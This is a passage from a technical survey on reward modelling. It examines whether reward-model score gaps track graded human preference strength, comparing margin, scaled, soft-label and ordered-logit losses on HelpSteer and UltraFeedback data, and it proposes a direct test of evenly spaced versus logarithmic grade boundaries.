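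Lu and Jiang compared nine ways of combining rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity on mathematics problems. These included Nash-MTL, which applies Nash bargaining to the training updates for the separate rewards, and smooth Tchebycheff, which concentrates on whichever reward is furthest from its target. In tests with one model, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, eight methods improved brevity and clarity at the expense of accuracy, and the model failed to learn with the ninth. Final accuracy was 53.5% when the model was trained for accuracy alone and 35.9% when it was trained on the plain sum of the rewards.

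With Qwen3, a newer model of similar size, only the plain sum caused this trade-off, so the benefit of a more elaborate rule depends on the model. On the older model, Smooth Tchebycheff was among the most accurate methods, at 44%, but its answers were three to four times as long as those from Lu and Jiang's method, which reached 42%.

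## Whether score gaps match graded judgements

Weighted sums, caps and logarithms all depend on the sizes of a reward model's score gaps, but standard training data record only which answer won. A reward model can therefore predict winners well even if its score gaps don't match how much better the winners are. Some datasets also record preference strength, with raters marking one answer as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than another. Researchers can use these grades to check whether score gaps grow with preference strength, and whether they grow in even steps or by constant factors.

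### What each view predicts

Suppose raters compare two answers on a seven-level scale, with three grades in favour of each answer and a tie in the middle. If the grades follow the score gap, each grade covers a range of gaps. Each step to a stronger preference adds the same amount to the gap on the linear view, but multiplies it by the same factor on the logarithmic view.

| Grade | Score gap with evenly spaced boundaries | Score gap with boundaries that triple |
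|---|---|---|
| Tie | Below 1 | Below 1 |
| Slightly better | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| Better | 3 to 5 | 3 to 9 |
| Much better | Above 5 | Above 9 |

The two columns differ only in the last boundary. Boundaries at 1 and 3 fit both a constant step of 2 and a constant factor of 3, so distinguishing the two views takes a third boundary. A seven-level scale has only three boundaries on each side, so it is a weak test.

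A score gap has a true zero, unlike a score, so its logarithm is meaningful. A Bradley–Terry gap is the log odds of one response being preferred to the other, so on the logarithmic view each step up in grade multiplies the log odds by a constant factor.

Most studies report correlations, not boundaries. Pearson's correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line. Spearman's correlation uses ranks instead of the numbers themselves, so it measures only how consistently larger gaps go with higher grades. Suppose four pairs have gaps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and grades of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Spearman's correlation is 1, while Pearson's is 0.96 and rises to 1 if we take the logarithm of each gap. In this example, a perfectly logarithmic relation lowers Pearson's correlation only slightly, and a few extreme gaps can lower it more. If Pearson's correlation is far below Spearman's, the relation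 is not a straight line, but its shape remains unknown.

### How consistent human grades are

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the main public datasets of graded preferences. Three to five raters compared each pair of answers and graded it from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They could not call a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences. For each pair, the researchers averaged the three most similar grades and rounded the result. Grades of −1, −1 and 1 therefore become 0, so a 0 in this dataset usually means that the raters disagreed, not that they found the answers equal.

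The raw grades agreed only moderately. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.489 when weighted to penalise large disagreements more than small ones. It rose to 0.843 after Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar grades for each pair and dropped the tenth of pairs where even those differed by more than two levels. Dropping the zeros raised it to 0.878. The two higher figures reflect the filtering more than the raters' consistency, since removing grades that disagree is bound to increase agreement.

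Raters also scored each answer by itself on a five-point scale of helpfulness. The difference between the two answers' scores correlated with the preference grade at 0.90 (Pearson). Slight preferences most often matched a difference of one point, and 93% of the strongest preferences matched a difference of three or four. This is only limited support for evenly spaced grades, because the same raters gave both kinds of judgement in one sitting and neither is a reward model's score. The five-point scale also missed small differences. When two answers had equal scores, the raters consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time.

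People do not always repeat their own judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers on a five-point scale that included "about the same", and later judged some pairs again. They preferred the same answer again in 34 of the 46 pairs (74%) where they had first graded it "much better", and in 17 of the 29 pairs (59%) where they had graded it "slightly better". Stronger preferences were repeated more often, as expected, but chance could produce this difference in samples this small.

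Stronger grades predicted more reliable choices in HelpSteer3, a larger Nvidia dataset. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) set aside one rater's judgement and kept the cases in which all the other raters preferred the same answer. The rater set aside agreed with them 96.4% of the time when the others' average grade was 1.5 or lower, and in all 3,929 cases when it was higher.

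That result does not measure how far apart the grades are. Agreement of 96.4% corresponds to log odds of 3.3, but agreement of 100% has no finite log odds, so "better" and "much better" cannot be placed on the scale. Khorasani and colleagues accept that their check does not establish equal spacing or calibration. Agreement this high also suggests that Nvidia had already filtered out conflicting judgements, as it did for HelpSteer2.

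A finer scale does not guarantee finer judgements. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines harm ratings on a 100-point scale, where the two ratings in a pair typically differ by about 15 points. It checks for raters who score two prompts with the same meaning more than 30 points apart, and for raters who score the more harmful of two prompts at least 15 points lower. These raters' scores may not even put prompts in the right order, so it makes little sense to ask whether the scores are evenly spaced.

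### Grade sizes set by hand

Developers who train on grades usually decide for themselves how far apart the grades should be. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three methods, including the margin loss from Llama 2. Meta tried margins of 0, 1, 2 and 3 for four grades running from "negligibly better" to "significantly better".

Wang and colleagues proposed the scaled loss, which multiplies the ordinary loss by the grade m:

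Loss = −m × log σ(gap)

With m = 3 for "much better", this has the same effect as showing the pair to the model three times.

The soft-label loss, which Apple used, turns each grade into a probability p that the preferred answer wins:

Loss = −p × log σ(gap) − (1 − p) × log σ(−gap)

Typical values of p are 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95.

The table compares how strongly each loss pushes training to widen the score gap on a pair whose gap is already 1.

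| Grade | Ordinary loss | Margin loss (1, 2, 3) | Scaled loss (1, 2, 3) | Soft-label loss (0.75, 0.85, 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Better | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Much better | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |

The margin and scaled losses use evenly spaced numbers and keep pushing the scores apart however wide the gap becomes, although more and more weakly. The soft-label loss has a target gap of ln(p/(1 − p)), where the loss is lowest. For the four typical probabilities, the targets are 0.62, 1.10, 1.73 and 2.94. Each target is 1.6 to 1.8 times the previous one, so evenly spaced probabilities produce nearly logarithmic spacing of the gaps. This seems to be accidental, and Afsharrad and colleagues call the numbers arbitrary.

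Using the grades helps a little. Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter reward model with each loss and tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with one better and one worse answer. The model scored 91.5% with both the ordinary and margin losses and 92.7% with the scaled loss. Starting from a model already trained to predict helpfulness scores raised these results to 92.7%, 93.0% and 93.7% respectively. In Khorasani and colleagues' experiments with DPO, adding margins of 1, 2 and 3 made no clear difference to a 1-billion-parameter model. An 8-billion-parameter model with the margins beat its plain DPO counterpart on 54.8% of 800 prompts, according to a separate reward model.

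Margins can also come from a reward function instead of human grades, in which case a developer has to choose a linear or logarithmic form. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) compares the two on writing positive film reviews. If d is the reward of the preferred review minus the reward of the other, the linear margin is proportional to d and the logarithmic margin to ln d. Both beat ordinary DPO. Models trained with logarithmic margins reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4 from the starting model, while those trained with linear margins needed a divergence of about 1 to reach the same reward. Results for a margin based on the difference between the logarithms of the two rewards were in between.

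This result favours the logarithm, but perhaps for a reason unrelated to perception. When d is below 1, ln d is negative, so a weak preference gets a lenient margin. Suppose the model gives both reviews the same score and the multiplier on the margin is 1. The push on the pair is then d/(1 + d) with the logarithmic margin and σ(d) with the linear one. For d = 0.1 and d = 0.5, the logarithmic margin gives pushes of 0.09 and 0.33, while the linear margin gives 0.52 and 0.62. The logarithmic margin therefore puts little weight on weak preferences and concentrates training on strong ones, much as the adaptive scaling of Hong and colleagues did. The test measured reward for a given amount of movement, not which margin better matches people's grades.

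### Learning the boundaries

Afsharrad and colleagues avoid choosing the sizes of the grades by learning the boundaries along with the scores. They use an ordered logit model, which treats each grade as the score gap plus random noise, sorted into ranges:

P(grade is k or lower) = σ(boundary above grade k − score gap)

With the evenly spaced boundaries at 1, 3 and 5 and a gap of 4, the model gives "better" a probability of 46%, "much better" 27%, "slightly better" 22% and a tie 4%, which leaves under 1% for a preference the other way. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the grade that the raters gave, so it is 0.77 if they said "better" and 1.51 if they said "slightly better". Training adjusts both the scores and the boundaries to reduce this loss.

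They trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. For comparison, they also trained a reward model with each of the three hand-set losses, froze it, and fitted boundaries to its score gaps. The table shows how well the predicted grades matched the human grades on 448 new HelpSteer2 pairs.

| Method | Exact grade | Within one level | Average error in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
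| Scaled loss, boundaries fitted afterwards | 10.9% | 37.1% | 2.67 |
| Margin loss, boundaries fitted afterwards | 16.1% | 48.7% | 2.18 |
| Soft-label loss, boundaries fitted afterwards | 12.9% | 47.8% | 1.73 |
| Scores and boundaries learned together | 29.7% | 72.5% | 1.06 |
| Predicting 0 for every pair | About 21% | About 55% | About 1.4 |

The last row is calculated from the grade frequencies that Wang and colleagues published. By this standard, the jointly trained model did learn something about preference strength, although it was exactly right only about 8 percentage points more often than a rule that always predicts 0. The other three models did worse than that rule.

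These poor results probably reflect how Afsharrad and colleagues fitted the boundaries. They used the same pairs that the reward models had trained on, and a model's gaps on those pairs can be a poor guide to its gaps on new ones. The margin loss, one of the three older losses, came within one level on 78% of the training pairs but only 49% of the new ones. The experiment therefore does not establish that ordinary scores lack information about preference strength. Fitting the boundaries on pairs the model had not seen would be a fairer comparison.

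On HelpSteer3, the jointly trained model predicted about 55% of new grades exactly and 85% within one level. Only about 6% of the training pairs there have a grade of 0, so always predicting 0 would do badly.

The new method also chose winners somewhat better. Afsharrad and colleagues tested it on two benchmarks with three starting models and two training datasets, for 12 comparisons in total. Its best version, which assumes the boundaries are symmetric around zero, beat all three hand-set losses in seven of them. On RewardBench, its average lead over the three was about 2 to 5 percentage points.

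Benchmarks such as RewardBench cannot show whether the grades are correctly spaced. When Afsharrad and colleagues randomly moved every training grade one level up or down, except where that would have taken it off the scale, the model scored 84.6% on RewardBench, compared with 84.3% for the original grades. Replacing half of the grades with random ones lowered the score to 75.7%. If errors of a whole level do not affect the score, the difference between even and logarithmic spacing would not either.

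The learned boundaries could in principle show which of the two views is right, but Afsharrad and colleagues only plot them over the course of training and do not analyse their spacing. Even exact values would be hard to interpret, because once every pair is in the right range, training can reduce the loss indefinitely by scaling up all the scores and boundaries by the same factor. To prevent this, Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared boundaries. The penalty is 2.6 times as large for boundaries at 1, 3 and 9 as for boundaries at 1, 3 and 5, so it discourages logarithmic spacing.

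### Calibration and the unit of a score gap

Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the ordinal model's errors were 87% smaller on average. A standard Bradley–Terry reward model scored the worse answer higher in 433 RewardBench pairs, by 3.83 points on average and at most about 20. The ordinal model did so in 282 pairs, by 0.50 points on average and at most about 2.5. The researchers conclude that the ordinal model's remaining mistakes are mostly on ambiguous pairs.

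The 87% figure depends on the scale of the scores. If we divide every score of the standard model by 7.6, its average error becomes 0.50 and its largest error about 2.6, nearly the same as the ordinal model's. In both models, the largest error is about five times the average. Dividing all the scores by one number changes no ranking, and a developer can offset its effect on later training by dividing the strength of the KL penalty, β, by the same number. The penalty on the boundaries also keeps the ordinal model's scores small, so we would expect smaller errors even if its confidence were no more appropriate.

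A fairer comparison would divide the size of each model's errors by its typical score gap on pairs it ranks correctly, but Afsharrad and colleagues do not report that gap. The fall in the number of errors, from 433 to 282, does not depend on the unit of the scores and is good evidence for the ordinal model.

Changing the unit of the scores can also fix calibration. A reward model is well calibrated if its score gaps predict how often people choose each answer, so that answers with a 1-point lead win 73% of the time. If they win only 60% of the time, their log odds of winning are 0.41, and a developer can multiply every score by 0.41 to match. If the same factor also works for leads of 2 and 3 points, the scores were linear in log odds and only the unit was wrong. If larger gaps need a smaller factor, the scale is curved. This check needs only ordinary choices between answers, but it tests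 how often an answer wins, not how much better people think it is.

The unit may also vary between prompts, because raters may choose less consistently when the request is unclear. Khorasani and colleagues therefore gave each prompt its own scale q, between 0.5 and 2. They tried two ways of combining it with a margin m:

margin in points: (gap − m)/q

margin in units of noise: gap/q − m

If m = 2 and q = 2, the target gap is 2 in the points version and 4 in the noise version. Measuring the gap in units of noise is a form of relative scaling, because the same grade then means a larger gap on a noisier prompt.

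With the 1-billion-parameter model, the two versions did about equally well. The noise version beat DPO on 56.9% of 800 prompts and the points version on 55.9%. HelpSteer3 has too little data per prompt to show which version describes raters better. Of its 22,756 training prompts with a clear preference, 22,112 have only one pair of answers. Choices on a single pair can't distinguish a small gap with little noise from a large gap with a lot of noise.

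The scale improved training. When Khorasani and colleagues also divided each answer's score by its length, the 8-billion-parameter model with learned scales beat the same model without them on 57.7% of prompts (95% interval, 54.3% to 61.0%). They do not claim that q measures the raters' noise, since it may also reflect how hard a prompt is or errors in the auxiliary models used to estimate it.

### Comparing one preference with another

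Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, avoid numerical grades altogether. A judge sees two pairs of answers and says in which pair the winner is further ahead. If A's lead over B is larger than C's lead over D, the training loss is

Loss = −log σ(gap between A and B − gap between C and D)

Training caps the gap between C and D and treats it as a fixed target, so this term changes only A and B.

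If a judge finds that A leads B by exactly as much as B leads C, then B's score must lie midway between A's and C's. With enough such comparisons, the order of the gaps determines the scores except for their zero and unit. This gives an interval scale without the judge having to say how large any gap is.

For their main experiments, Chittepu and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which several AI judges score each answer. They treated the difference between two answers' scores as the true strength of the preference and used it to determine which of two preferences was stronger. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model and compared its DPO score gaps with the true strengths. The method has two variants. One uses every pair equally often as the stronger preference, while the other draws pairs at random, so strong preferences appear in that role more often.

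| Training method | Accuracy | Spearman | Pearson | Win rate against standard DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 71.2% | 0.30 | 0.29 | – |
| True strength as the margin | 71.9% | 0.35 | 0.34 | 61.3% |
| Loss multiplied by true strength | 72.1% | 0.35 | 0.34 | 53.7% |
| Compared preferences, each pair equally often | 80.0% | 0.37 | 0.24 | 57.8% |
| Compared preferences, random pairs | 71.1% | 0.37 | 0.36 | 62.4% |

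Standard DPO doesn't use preference strengths in training, but its score gaps still correlate weakly with them. A Pearson correlation of 0.29 means a straight line accounts for about 9% of the variation. The two correlations are almost equal, so there is no sign of a curved relationship. Noise in the AI judges' scores lowers both correlations and could hide a curve.

The variant with 80% accuracy is the exception, with a high Spearman correlation for this group but the lowest Pearson correlation. Chittepu and colleagues infer that its gaps rank the preferences well but are not linearly related to their strengths. The relationship could be logarithmic, or a few very large gaps could be lowering the Pearson correlation. One could check by taking the logarithm of each gap's size, keeping its sign, and recalculating Pearson's correlation. If it rose to about 0.37, a logarithm would explain the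 difference, but Chittepu and colleagues do not report this calculation. They report that this variant classifies weak preferences better and strong ones worse than the other methods, which suggests that the way of sampling pairs changed the shape of the relationship.

Closer agreement with the grades did not always mean better answers. Using the strength as a margin and using it to multiply the loss led to almost the same correlations, but their win rates were 61.3% and 53.7% respectively. The difference in win rates was larger in a second experiment, in which the AI model GPT-4.1-mini compared preferences from a set of 5,000. Multiplying the loss produced the highest correlations (Spearman 0.17, Pearson 0.15) but a win rate of only 50.7%, while comparing preferences produced slightly lower correlations (0.16 and 0.14) and a win rate of 62.2%. A reward model trained on UltraFeedback judged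 these win rates, so it may share that dataset's biases.

AI models supplied the strengths in both experiments, so the correlations describe how well DPO's gaps match AI judges' scores. Human grades might follow a different curve.

*ResponseRank* (2025) also learns from the order of preference strengths, but infers it from indirect signals. One possible signal is response time, since Xing found that people decided faster when the options differed more. Such signals are noisy and depend on other things too. A slow rater may be slow on every pair, and long answers take longer to read. *ResponseRank* therefore sorts comparisons only within groups of similar cases and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger score gaps. Because it uses only the order, it doesn't have to assume that twice the hesitation means twice the doubt.

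### A direct test

None of these studies fits both evenly spaced and logarithmic boundaries to the same human grades. A test would need scores and grades from separate sources, because a model trained on the grades can adjust its scores to fit them. One group of raters could choose the better answer in each pair, which yields Bradley–Terry scores, and another could grade how much better it is.

The two views disagree mainly about large gaps, which are hard to measure directly. With the boundaries in the first table and the ordered logit model, a pair with a gap of 7 should receive the grade "much better" 88% of the time if the boundaries are evenly spaced, and 12% of the time if they triple. A dozen grades would usually be enough to tell these predictions apart. But the better answer in such a pair wins 99.9% of choices, so researchers would need about a thousand choices to see the worse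 answer win once.

They could instead use eight answers to the same prompt, each about 1 point better than the last, so that raters prefer the better of two adjacent answers about 73% of the time. With 200 choices per adjacent pair, or 1,400 in all, the estimated gaps would add up to about 7, with a standard error of about 0.4. The answers should not come from closely related models, because Bakshi and colleagues found that choices between such models are more one-sided than their scores predict.

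The ladder also allows a check that hardly depends on how choices are modelled. Suppose A leads B by 3.5 points, B leads C by 3.5, and raters grade both leads "better". A then leads C by 7. Raters should call that lead "much better" if the boundaries are evenly spaced, but still "better" if each boundary is three times the one before.

The grading scale should have nine or eleven levels, to give more boundaries to compare, and it should include "about equal", which HelpSteer2 left out. Researchers should keep every individual grade instead of an average of the most similar ones, and ask some raters to grade the same pairs again. Repeated grades would show whether judgements become noisier as the gap grows. The ordered logit model assumes that the noise stays constant, so growing noise could appear in the fit as a different spacing of the grades. Weber's experiments left the same ambiguity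 about sensations of weight.

Researchers could then fit three versions of the ordered logit model to most of the prompts: one with evenly spaced boundaries, one with boundaries that grow by a constant factor, and one with unrestricted boundaries. The version that gives the highest probability to the grades on the remaining prompts would describe the raters best, and the unrestricted version would show how well each simple rule fits by comparison. Each prompt should have its own unit, as in Khorasani and colleagues' method. The choices fix the unit of the scores, so the boundaries would need no penalty.

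If the boundaries did turn out to triple from grade to grade, the grades would follow the logarithm of the score gap, and recovering the gap would mean undoing that compression. Margins would then have to rise by a constant factor, for example 1, 3 and 9 instead of the usual 1, 2 and 3. Taking logarithms of the grades or margins would compress the gap further. A developer who wanted scores to reflect how strongly raters feel a preference rather than how consistently they choose would keep the evenly spaced numbers.
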